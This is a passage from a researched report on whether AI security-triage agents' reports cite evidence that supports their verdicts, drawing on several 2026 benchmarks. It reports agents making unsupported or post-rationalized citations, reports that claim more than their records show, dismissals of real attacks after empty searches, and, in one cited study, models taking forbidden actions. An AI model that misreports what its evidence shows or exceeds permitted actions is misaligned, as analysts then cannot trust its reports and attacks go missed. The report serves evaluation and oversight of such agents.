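| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet could still find the value, and it listed the right records for the second question in all 64 cases. Its mistake was to treat a record that contained the value as the record the agent had cited.

An evaluator with only an answer key would have missed most of the improvement. Across all 64 cases, the table raised Sonnet's agreement with the full record only from 46 to 49, while its grounded answers rose from 26 to 49. The four wrong guesses out of 26 looked just like the 22 correct ones, and an investigator who had only the same evidence couldn't have picked them out.

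The readers guessed more when they saw the agent's own account. In a companion experiment on the same cases, both readers first received the tool log alone, and in all 64 cases they correctly said they couldn't tell what the agent had cited. Once they also received the agent's account, which contained identifiers but no table, Luna made 27 unsupported assertions and Sonnet made 28. Asking a second model wouldn't have solved this, because in the experiment that tested the table, both readers gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases without the table.

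The researchers also replaced identifiers such as in-3 with random labels. With these labels and no table, Luna's unsupported assertions fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet still made 26. A simple program that matched text and looked up bindings did better than either model. It gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with or without the table, and abstained in the 28 that needed it. With the table and the original identifiers, each model still gave 15 ungrounded answers out of 64. Some named an extra record, others missed one, and others abstained when the evidence was sufficient.

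The study is limited to cases from 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and its questions concern exact text matches, which are simpler than most claims about an intrusion. The researchers removed the bindings deliberately, so the results don't show how often real systems lose them. They chose Sonnet after seeing Luna's results and collected one answer per condition. No human investigators took part. Stronger models might abstain more often, but they couldn't establish a link that the evidence doesn't contain.

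Counting justified abstentions separately is probably the most useful idea for a SOC. If the agent had written "the search of other machines timed out" in the flawed FIN-22 report and dropped claim 6, the remaining claims would score six out of seven. Required coverage would stay at two out of four, and the analyst would know which search to run again.

### Who decides whether a record supports a claim?

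Deciding whether evidence supports a claim usually takes judgement, but a program can settle some cases, such as whether R3 names the spreadsheet application as the parent program. The checker in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compares exact claims with stored values mechanically. For claims that need interpretation, it calls a separate model that sees only the claim and the cited content, to reduce the influence of the investigating model's reasoning. If the checker can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim without consulting a model.

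The researchers tested the checker on 2,586 requirements from personal-assistant tasks, which people had marked as met or unmet. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the checker found 97% of the unmet requirements, and 94% of its flags were correct. The strongest rival found 94%, and 90% of its flags were correct. The researchers also inserted faults into other runs, and the checker caught 97% of them while flagging 2% of the clean versions. Alert investigations may be harder to check, but many claims about telemetry concern times, addresses and program names, which suit mechanical checks.

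A pointer can pass a mechanical check without providing sufficient evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' medical test, from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but a model judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. One answer said that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation, but the quotation gave the dose and omitted the 12 weeks. Most of the gap came from incomplete quotations. When another model looked for the missing evidence in the sections Opus had read, the supported share rose to 85.1%. Similarly, an agent in a SOC might report three connections but cite the record of only one. The claim may well be true, but the reviewer has to find the other two records.

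Model judges differ widely in how strict they are. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic judges over the same cited answers about scientific papers. The share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18% across judges. On a separate set of human-labelled examples, the strictest judge accepted only 25% of the citations that did support their claim, so many of its flags were probably false alarms. The most lenient judge accepted 90% of the supporting citations, but also 46% of those that did not support their claim.

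The judges also disagreed about which citations to flag. In a comparison of three judges, one would accept 60% to 80% of the citations another had flagged. One of the three was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models may agree more often. Even so, a support rate reported without naming the judge is close to useless for comparing products, because a vendor could improve its figure by switching to a more lenient judge.

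People also disagree, though less than this. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators gave the same answer on 87.8% of 49 claims. Model judges agreed with one of them on 80.4% to 90.2% of a larger sample. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that this annotator had accepted, which the researchers attributed to the model applying a stricter standard for overstatement. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their two annotators scored 0.85 with each other on 70 cases, and the model judge scored 0.86 and 0.81 with them. Both annotators also co-wrote the paper, so outside raters might agree less.

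No SOC could have people rate every pointer at a volume like the supercomputing centre's 25,000 alerts a day. Human labels are more useful for measuring how often an automatic judge is wrong. Goo and colleagues used them to set a threshold that should catch a chosen share of unsupported citations. A threshold that caught 90% of easy cases, where the citation led to an unrelated passage from the same paper, caught only 37% of harder ones, where the passage was on topic but didn't establish the claim. After recalibration on harder examples, the threshold again caught the chosen share, but people had more flags to review.

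A SOC that labels its own examples should therefore include near misses, such as the pointer to R4 for the claim that the user opened the attachment. The judge also needs the whole record. Goo and colleagues warn that truncating a passage can make the unsupported rate look several times higher than it is.

### Did the model rely on the record it cited?

A pointer can score well on every rate even if the record played no part in the model's decision. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) explicitly requires the cited document to have influenced the statement. A model can instead settle on an answer and then find a source that fits, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. In their experiment,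 up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with better controls. The researchers gave a model five passages and a question, and it answered with citations. They then copied four words from its answer into a passage it hadn't cited for that statement, and asked again. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still there.

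On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of citations moved to the altered passage, compared with 3% on a set based on other web pages. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small and dates from 2024, so the figures may not apply to current agents. Three versions trained to search for correct answers did no better. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model may simply have been following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage now contained some of the answer's wording.

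For a single alert, a correct pointer is usually enough. Faithfulness matters more when a SOC decides how far to trust the agent on future alerts. If the agent called FIN-22 malicious because the file name contained the word "invoice", then cited R3 and R5 because they fitted that verdict, it would be right this time. But it might escalate the next genuine invoice for the same reason.

A SOC could test for this by removing R3 and the connection records from the search results and rerunning the case. If the verdict stays the same, the agent probably didn't depend on them, unless the remaining records were enough to justify the verdict. The SOC would also need to repeat the unedited case several times, since an agent can reach different verdicts on identical evidence. Khan and Bhuyan show that such a test can mislead without a control. In one version of their experiment, models cited the passage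 in every case without the added words and in 79% to 90% of cases with them. The second figure alone would look like strong evidence of unfaithful citation.

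## How often do agents' citations hold up?

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published results for eleven models on APTInvestBench, their set of reconstructed attacks. On average, the agents retrieved enough evidence to establish 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could support, but cited enough in their reports to establish only 25.0%.

The 25.0% is a form of required coverage, so it falls when an agent leaves evidence out, even if everything it cites is sound. It doesn't mean that three quarters of the citations were wrong. An attack action can go unsupported because the logs are missing, the agent never finds the evidence, or the agent finds it but doesn't cite it. The benchmark counts these failures separately.

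### Where the evidence goes missing

Wang and colleagues based the attacks on published reports of real intrusions and generated logs that mix each attack with ordinary activity. Fewer than 0.07% of the 16.4 million records belong to an attack. The researchers then made 370 cases by removing parts of the logs in different ways. Running every agent on all of them would have been expensive, so the comparison of models covers 47 cases from ten attacks.

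An agent starts with three alerts, one from the attack and two from harmless activity, and has to work out which is which. It can search the logs but not change them. Its report lists each activity it considers part of the attack, with pointers to the log records. Hypotheses go in a separate section, where pointers earn no credit. The software accepts only pointers to records that the agent's searches returned, so the test can't measure how often models invent references.

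The scoring uses four counts:

- N is the number of attack actions in the cases.
- R is how many of them the available logs contain enough evidence to establish.
- O is how many of those the agent retrieved enough evidence for.
- K is how many of those the report cites enough evidence for.

The share of all attack actions that a report establishes is K/N = R/N × O/R × K/O. For GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, this is 81.8% × 75.5% × 63.8% = 39.4%. The logs were insufficient for 18.2% of the actions. The agent missed available evidence for 20.0%, and retrieved but did not cite enough evidence for another 22.4%. The headline figures divide by R instead of N, so agents aren't penalized for evidence that was never logged.

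A SOC can collect more logs if R is low, but that won't help an agent that already has the records and leaves them out of its report. In one run, MiniMax-M3 investigated the Spyder attack. Its twelfth search returned 22 records with complete evidence for five attack actions, including the delivery of the first malicious file. Its report didn't cite enough evidence for any of the five.

The count of retrieved evidence may overstate what the agent saw, because it includes records that may have appeared only as a shortened preview. In an earlier set of 64 runs with MiniMax-M3, Wang and colleagues checked the saved output for 38 actions whose evidence the agent had retrieved but not sufficiently cited, and confirmed that the complete evidence was there for 25. Even for those 25, the saved output can't show whether the model used the evidence.

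The count of cited evidence is strict, crediting a record only when the report cites it under the activity it supports. GPT-6 Astra retrieved evidence for all 13 actions in one attack but got credit for only ten. For one of the other three, the report did cite the record counted as missing, but in the description of a program. Such cases matter little overall, since coverage rose by at most 1.9 percentage points in each of the four agent frameworks the researchers checked when they counted citations from almost anywhere in the report.

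### Newer models search better

The table shows the seven strongest of the eleven models, all running in the Codex framework.

| Model (results from September 2026) | Evidence retrieved (O/R) | Retrieved evidence cited (K/O) | Evidence cited (K/R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 63.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 60.0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 71.4% | 41.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 45.7% | 66.9% | 30.6% |
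| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.8% | 64.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.5% | 56.8% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.6% | 55.8% | 27.7% |

The other four are older MiniMax models, which cited enough evidence for only 4.0% to 9.7% of the actions and pull the average down. Without them, the averages would be about 57% for retrieval and 36% for citation.

Retrieval improved by almost 18 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, but the share of retrieved evidence that reached the report fell. Part of the drop probably occurred because a model that finds more also has harder evidence to cite. On 38 actions for which all eleven models had retrieved enough evidence, GPT-5.5 cited enough for 78.9% and GPT-6 Astra for 76.3%, so there is no sign that the newer model is better at citing what it finds.

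GPT-6 Astra's reports were also incomplete. In cases with at least three actions to establish, it cited sufficient evidence for at least one action 95.3% of the time and for at least half of the actions 44.2% of the time. It never cited sufficient evidence for all of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 4.7% of those cases.

Agents did particularly badly when they had to combine records. Across the eleven models, reports established 42.8% of the actions that a single record could prove, but 11.6% of those that needed two complementary records. Retrieval accounts for part of the gap, since agents retrieved the necessary evidence for 60.1% of the single-record actions and 28.1% of the two-record actions.

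These results come from generated logs, and the ten attacks are based on only nine real incidents. GPT-6 Astra's lead over MiniMax-M3 holds when the researchers vary the mix of incidents, but GPT-5.6 Sol's lead is less certain. The test included no models from Anthropic or Google, and models newer than GPT-6 Astra may do better.

### How sound are the citations themselves?

One sign of how well citations hold up is how often agents cite background records, which show ordinary activity, as part of an attack. None of the roughly 940 citations in GPT-6 Astra's reports led to a background record. The share was about 4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 18% for GPT-5.5, and about 30% for MiniMax-M3. These aren't exact error rates, because a background record can provide legitimate context. But the best models rarely mistake ordinary activity for part of the attack, and a reviewer who checks one of their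 citations will usually find something relevant.

A cited record can be relevant to a sentence without supporting it. Wang and colleagues read 56 older reports by MiniMax-M3 and checked how each one described a chosen attack action. Only 17 mentioned the action. Five of those included a specific detail that the cited records didn't support, four had no further error, and the researchers couldn't settle the other eight.

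One of these reports described connections at ten-minute intervals but cited two connections almost 75 minutes apart. Both records existed and both belonged to the attack, so checking the pointers alone would not have caught the error. If the company's analysts had relied on the report to search other machines, they would have looked for the wrong pattern.

### What happens when logs are missing?

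Few SOCs keep every log, so Wang and colleagues ran the agents under seven logging conditions. The table shows how much evidence the remaining logs contained and how much of it the agents used.

| Logs available | Actions the logs can support | GPT-6 Astra: evidence retrieved | GPT-6 Astra: evidence cited | Eleven-model average: evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All logs | 97.3% | 80.3% | 50.8% | 29.5% |
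| Logs from individual computers only | 85.3% | 79.5% | 56.8% | 25.2% |
| Network logs only | 37.3% | 77.8% | 55.6% | 34.4% |
| Only the last 4 to 8 hours, depending on the source | 65.3% | 62.2% | 37.8% | 20.9% |
| A random half of network event groups removed | 94.7% | 74.2% | 38.7% | 17.9% |
| Evidence of one chosen action removed | 85.3% | 79.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| The same number of harmless records removed | 97.3% | 71.8% | 38.5% | 18.2% |

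The agents' scores count only actions that the remaining logs could support, and the mix of cases differs between rows. The average can therefore be highest with network logs only, even though most of the attack can't be established from them. In one such case, GPT-5.6 Sol cited enough evidence for six of the seven actions that the network logs could support, or 86%. The attack had ten actions, so the report established 60% of it. The agent sensibly listed possible data theft as a hypothesis, since the logs couldn't show it.

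A fairer comparison uses the same actions under both conditions. When the agents lost the network logs but kept those from individual computers, average coverage fell only from 27.5% to 25.9%. But the reports no longer established 35.5% of the actions they had established before, and newly established actions replaced most of these. In 32 of the 44 losses, the agent hadn't retrieved enough evidence the second time, while in the other 12 it had retrieved the evidence but hadn't cited enough of it.

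When some logs are missing, an agent can fail to find evidence in the logs that remain. In one attack, the logs from a single computer showed which program had created a malicious file. An agent running MiniMax-M3 found that evidence when it had all the logs. Without the network logs, it tried to search a web-access log that was no longer available and never retrieved the records it needed, although it had a list of the remaining sources.

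Some of this instability is probably unrelated to the logs, since the researchers compared single runs. When they removed only harmless records, the reports still lost support for about 26% of the actions they had previously established. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the cases differ. Even so, a SOC that tests a logging change also needs to run the agent repeatedly on unchanged logs.

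### Correct verdicts without the evidence

Most research on security agents doesn't measure evidence this closely. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and March 2026. They concluded that researchers have built agents that can act but whose behaviour others can't yet audit.

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, April 2026) scored both the verdicts and the findings of an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 simulated cloud incidents. The agent, which used an unnamed "frontier" model, recognised 97.1% of the attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms, but it reported just 41.9% of the "novel findings". These are facts it could learn only by searching, such as which storage folders an intruder opened with a stolen password.

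To catch agents that merely restate the alert, the researchers had their model judge start from the assumption that nothing happened and give credit only for concrete evidence. But the paper doesn't report a separate score from this judge. The 41.9% comes from a program that compares the wording of the agent's report with findings written by security engineers. The program uses ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, and accepts a match above 0.42.

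The engineers recorded the relevant event identifiers and timestamps for each finding, but the matching doesn't use them, so an agent can earn credit for a finding without pointing to any log entry. The program agreed with human ratings 91.3% of the time. Begimher and colleagues chose the 0.42 threshold because it gave the highest agreement on those ratings, so agreement on new reports could be lower.

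The 41.9% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by category. Coverage was 41.9% for unauthorised access, 35.7% for password guessing, 25.2% for configuration errors and 18.0% for malicious files. An average of these has to be lower than the highest, and weighting them by the number of attacks in each category gives about 34%.

By either figure, the agent was much better at recognising an attack than at establishing what happened in it. The agent ran every tool the researchers expected in every investigation, so a log of its searches would have looked complete. Begimher and colleagues attribute the low score on malicious files to the logs, which covered activity in the cloud account but not inside individual machines.

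Other benchmarks have had similar results. *SecRespond* (July 2026) gave 23 models disk copies from ten compromised cloud servers, along with the alerts and security scans for each. The agents reliably found the problems that the alerts flagged but had trouble finding intrusions that had raised no alert. No model found and fixed everything on any server. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (March 2026) tested eleven models on incident analysis and alert triage, and also concluded that their reasoning and reliability needed to improve.

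### Correct facts with invalid citations

Some bad citations have causes other than poor searching. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave three models prepared evidence from Android phones and asked them for reports with references. The models had no tools and didn't need to search for anything. The researchers ran them between 15 and 17 July 2026, then split the six reports into 612 claims and checked each one.

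The first case used a public set of phone data. The models received 2,192 records, and the researchers had identified 27 facts that a report should contain.

| Model (July 2026) | Facts included | Supported claims | Valid citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27 of 27 | 156 of 203 | 168 of 189 (88.9%) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 27 of 27 | 175 of 202 | 145 of 189 (76.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 of 27 | 85 of 142 | 0 of 135 (0%) |

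All three models would have received full marks on a test that checked only for the expected facts. Qwen wrote a larger share of supported claims than Gemini but gave fewer valid citations, so accuracy in claims and accuracy in citations don't guarantee each other.

Das and colleagues don't explain why Llama scored zero. They note that a citation can fail because it gives the wrong identifier for a real record or because it refers to evidence outside the accepted set. A missing citation would also count as a failure, because the score divides valid citations by the number required. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and 60% of its claims had support in the evidence, so it seems unlikely to have missed all 135 citations by chance. One consistent mistake, such as using the wrong kind of identifier throughout, seems more likely, but the published counts can't confirm it.

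If Llama used the wrong format consistently, a simple program might be able to repair the references, but if it invented them, an investigator would have to find the evidence for every claim from scratch.

In the second case, the researchers gave the models 65 records from another phone and decided in advance that none justified a reportable finding, so a correct report would have contained no findings. The models wrote 65 claims in total, of which 17 made no factual statement. Of the other 48, eight were supported by the records, 38 had no support, one contradicted the records and one overstated them. Llama did best, with only three factual claims, all unsupported.

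This test was deliberately extreme, but SOC agents regularly face alerts where they should report that the records show nothing important. The study had only one report per model in each case, so it can't show how much the results vary. Three doctoral researchers, who wrote the paper with a colleague, labelled the claims themselves. Their first and second assessments agreed on 494 of the 612 claims (81%), and they had to resolve the rest.

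### Good explanations and false alarms

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) found that when models correctly identified an attack, they explained it fairly well. Their explanations averaged 3.79 out of 5 for alert triage and between 4.23 and 4.64 for three more specific tasks. The paper's benchmark, AuditBench, contains 51 scenarios with logs from Windows and Linux machines. The paper came out in June 2026, but the models it tested are from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

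Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models under test, also scored the explanations. It compared each explanation with a description of the attack but did not check the log lines it cited, so an explanation could score well even if it cited the wrong lines. Two of the researchers also rated 30 explanations. Their agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.41, though their ratings were within one point of each other 93.3% of the time.

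The scores also leave out all explanations of false alarms. In one set of harmless logs, divided into 145 segments, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 as malicious and GPT-5 flagged 12. Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms raised by at least four of the five models. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on the names of files, programs or scheduled tasks. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as the most damning evidence.

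That task existed under that name, and the researchers found the models' reasoning consistent with the logs, so a pointer to the task's record would pass the tests of existence and support. It would fail the test of sufficiency because administrators also schedule tasks that clear logs. A SOC that measured only whether pointers support their claims would give this false alarm a good score. The false-alarm label is sometimes debatable, since four of the 19 involved activity that some security teams would want to investigate, such as switching off system integrity checks.

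### What does the citation point to?

A high score also depends on what the evaluator accepts as evidence. In *DeepFaith* (July 2026), Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert raised the share of supported claims in incident reports from 68% to 92% using LLaMA-2-13B, an older model from 2023. Their system gives the model a structured summary of the attack and tells it to write only what the summary supports. It then compares the claims with the summary and asks for a new report if fewer than 80% match.

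The summary comes from other AI models, which estimate how far the attack has progressed, pick out the important events and choose a response. In the paper's example, one of them estimates a 78% probability that the intruder is moving from one machine to another. If that estimate were wrong, a report that repeated it would still count as supported. A reviewer would have to check the original logs to catch the error.

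The 92% also uses the same measure that decides whether the system accepts a report, which makes a high score easier to reach. Without that final check, the score was 86%, so most of the improvement did not come from the check. The threshold is still lenient for a SOC. In the worked example, the system accepts a report in which 83% of the claims match the summary, so about one in six lacks support.

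Links to general reference works can inflate a score in a similar way. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of the techniques that intruders use. In the FIN-22 case, an agent could link its claim about the encoded script to the catalogue's entry on such scripts, and most of its other claims to similar entries. A vendor could then report that nearly all of the agent's statements had linked evidence, although none of the links showed what happened on FIN-22. The catalogue entry supports the general statement that intruders encode scripts, but only R1 and R2 show that this machine ran one at 09:14. A SOC should therefore ask what share of an agent's claims about an incident link to the SOC's own records.

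## What evidence should an agent need before it closes an alert?

An agent that escalates an alert can cite records of the suspicious activity, but an agent that closes one often has to claim that something did not happen, for example that no other machine contacted a suspicious address. For such a claim, the agent can only cite a search that returned nothing.

### What does an empty search show?

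In the FIN-22 case, claim 6 is that no other company machine had contacted the outside address in the past 30 days, and R8 is the stored result of the search behind it, which found nothing. R8 supports the claim only if the search would have found such a contact. The query must name the right field and write the address in the same format as the logs. The firewall must log traffic from every company machine, including laptops that staff use at home, and its logs must go back the full 30 days.

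Security teams often lack the logs they need. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 incidents the company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. In its catch-all category of findings, missing logs ranked second, behind the lack of multifactor authentication. Problems with log retention had doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls keep logs for only seven days by default, or even 24 hours. If the agent searched a firewall with the seven-day setting, 23 of the 30 days would go unchecked, but the result would look just like R8.

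Intruders also delete logs, so a gap in the logs can be a reason to escalate. In an earlier set of Sophos cases, from January 2022 to mid-2023, logs were missing in nearly 42%. IT-Online reported that intruders had disabled or wiped them in 82% of those cases.

Software faults can cause gaps in logs that nobody notices at first. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs* (2024) describes a bug that disrupted uploads of some Microsoft customers' security logs from 2 September 2024. Cybersecurity Dive reported a partial loss of more than two weeks of data, which affected Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, and other products. OpenAI (2026) found in February that a missing setting had made it drop audit-log events from part of its developer platform. The company had no alarm for a fall in log volume and learned of the fault from a customer. An agent that searched for one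 of the lost events would probably have received an empty result and no error message.

Even a working log can miss individual operations. In a case from *SherAgent* (2026), which tests an agent that traces attacks through logs, a program copied a file from a shared folder, but the log did not record the program reading the file.

In March 2023, the security product SentinelOne raised an alert about a desktop app from the telephone software company 3CX. Intruders had tampered with the app. 3CX's chief executive later explained that his team had treated the alert as a false positive because VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, found nothing, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023). The team repeated the scan a few days later and got the same result. A clean scan shows only that those products don't recognise the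 file as malicious, so running it again added little. When a customer suggested contacting SentinelOne, a 3CX employee replied that there were too many antivirus companies to call, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses the breach to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence for their verdicts.

How much an empty search should reduce suspicion depends on how often the same search would come back empty during a real attack. Bayes' rule gives

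odds of an attack after the search = odds before × P(empty | attack) ÷ P(empty | harmless).

Suppose a search always comes back empty when the alert is harmless, and comes back empty in one attack out of ten. An empty result then cuts the odds of an attack to a tenth of what they were. If the relevant log is missing, the search comes back empty in both cases, so an empty result doesn't change the odds.

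### How agents treat empty searches

Tsegai and colleagues measured this with their triage test, ALERT-BENCH (October 2026). It replays four days of logs from a prepared attack scenario through a working SIEM. The agent receives one alert, chooses its own searches, and must either dismiss or escalate the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 relate to the attack. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 (April 2025) with five common ways of organising an agent's work.

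| Method | How it works | Attack alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a decision | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen after reading the last result | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, after which the model criticises and revises its own decision | 51.1% |
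| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | An investigation, after which the model writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 70.2% |

The figures for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from other counts in the paper. Extra computing didn't help CoVe, which processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt but missed far more attacks.

The agents were much more likely to dismiss an attack when their searches returned no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records and 30.3% when it found at least one. The rates were 96.2% and 37.6% for Self-Refine, and 80.0% and 27.6% for Direct-Prompt. The other two methods dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when they had no records. On harmless alerts, finding records changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

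Across the five methods, 1,148 investigations ended in a dismissal without a single record, 937 of them for harmless alerts and 211 for attack alerts. Tsegai and colleagues don't calculate the share of attacks, but it is 18.4% (211 ÷ 1,148). Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the sample (225 of 1,247), so closing alerts at random would have produced almost the same share. By the same calculation, attacks made up only about 9% of the dismissals that followed at least one successful search.

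The empty searches may not have caused the mistakes, since some alerts may be both hard to search for and easy to mistake for harmless activity. But Direct-Prompt and ReAct made similar decisions on 120 attack alerts where both retrieved records. Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct did worse overall partly because its investigations more often ended without any records, and further searching didn't fix that. It escalated 86.5% of attacks when no search came back empty and 11.9% after two empty results.

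Asking the model to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. In 74 of the 95 changes, the model had retrieved no new records and had only reinterpreted what it already had. CoVe corrected 25 decisions and made 132 correct ones wrong. Self-Refine raised the number of harmless alerts the model escalated from 8 to 65, while CoVe cut the number of attacks it caught from 121 to 67.

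None of the five methods consistently investigated harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. Four of them had fewer successful searches before dismissing. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

Disagreement between the five methods was a useful warning. At least one method escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, while the best single method escalated 134. Escalating every alert that any method flagged would also have sent analysts 143 harmless alerts, and still missed 26 attack alerts.

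### How strict should the standard for dismissal be?

Because a missed attack usually costs far more than a needless escalation, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) derives a threshold for escalation from the two costs. Let p be the probability that the alert is an attack, C<sub>FN</sub> the cost of missing an attack and C<sub>FP</sub> the cost of a needless escalation. Dismissal has an expected cost of p × C<sub>FN</sub>, and escalation has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C<sub>FP</sub>. Escalation is therefore at least as good when

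p ≥ C<sub>FP</sub> ÷ (C<sub>FP</sub> + C<sub>FN</sub>).

If missing an attack is 999 times as bad as escalating needlessly, the agent should escalate whenever the probability of an attack is at least 0.1%. Of the ALERT-BENCH alerts dismissed without records, 18.4% were attacks. Closing those alerts as a group would make sense only if a missed attack were less than about 4.4 times as bad as a needless escalation, and few SOCs would accept that ratio.

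The formula needs a reliable probability, and a language model's stated confidence is a poor substitute. The formula also treats all missed attacks as equally serious, although a missed web scan usually matters less than missed data theft. The same paper adds a safety rule that escalates highly uncertain alerts even when they fall slightly below the threshold. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) also requires escalation when uncertainty is high, but it archives alerts below a strict confidence level for optional review, which in practice dismisses them if nobody has time to look.

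An analyst who reviews the agent's verdict may not catch a wrong dismissal. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* that analysts missed three times as many attacks when an AI had told them the activity was safe as when they worked without it. The agent therefore has to meet the evidence standard before it issues its verdict.

### AIDA, a stricter procedure

Tsegai and colleagues built an agent called AIDA to impose such a standard. It divides the work among three roles, each played by a language model, and a program that runs the searches:

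1. The Strategist reads the alert and chooses up to five searches. The program, called the Executor, runs them and writes each result to a ledger. The ledger is append-only, so the agents can add entries but not overwrite them.
2. The Strategist commits itself to a thesis, which classifies the alert as an attack or as harmless and cites the ledger entries that support this.
3. The Adversary reads the thesis and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It checks whether the cited facts appear in the ledger, then records any contradiction or important gap.
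4. The Judge weighs the thesis and the challenge against the evidence. It either decides the alert or names the missing evidence and sends the case back for another round. After three rounds, it has to decide.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either evidence that the activity has a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closure, and a search that finds nothing isn't sufficient by itself.

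In one case, AIDA investigated seven successful logins to a single email account, all made within three minutes from the same internal address. The Strategist proposed escalating the alert, with a confidence of 0.95, because the logins looked automated. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins and no outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same records. The Judge agreed and dismissed the alert.

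The alert was harmless, so dismissing it was correct, but the evidence didn't show that a mail program had made the connections. An intruder with a stolen password and control of an office computer could have produced the same seven logins. A record of the program that opened the connections would have been better evidence, and so would a record of the same login pattern on earlier days.

The Judge's instructions also allow such dismissals in more cases than the paper's description suggests. They let the Judge accept a dismissal if the alert itself contains no sign of attacker tools, scanning or unusual behaviour. A login with a stolen password may contain none of these. Compromised identities, including stolen passwords, were the root cause in 67% of Sophos' cases, so a SOC that adopts this procedure should probably require a positive explanation for an unusual login before dismissing the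 alert.

### Did the stricter procedure work?

On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA dismissed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five earlier methods. Escalating only the attack alerts would have meant escalating 18.0%, so AIDA was close to the minimum needed to catch them all. Of the alerts AIDA dismissed, 99.3% were harmless.

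AIDA also made more tool calls before dismissing an alert (4.79 on average) than before escalating one (2.27). Every attack investigation found at least one record, and only ten had a tool call that returned nothing. Four of those ten ended in dismissal, and they made up more than half of the attacks AIDA missed.

Most of the gain in caught attacks seems to come from the Strategist. In a separate test on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attack-related, the Strategist alone caught 92.6% of the attacks, the same share as the full system. Adding the Adversary and the Judge reduced false alarms from five to one. On the full set, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time to dismiss a harmless alert, so it caught no attacks that the Strategist would have dismissed.

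With GPT-4.1, the Judge also decided every case in the first round, so the results can't show whether sending an investigation back for missing evidence would help that model. Among the other models tested, GPT-OSS 120B corrected seven wrong decisions in later rounds and reversed no correct ones, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18 and reversed 33 correct ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EpiSEM-Bench*, found similar differences among ten models on tasks outside security. They hid facts that determined whether an action, such as a payment, was allowed, then offered a tool that would reveal them. All ten models took forbidden actions on fewer tasks when they had the tool, but they varied in whether they used it, and obtaining the facts did not always lead to the right action.

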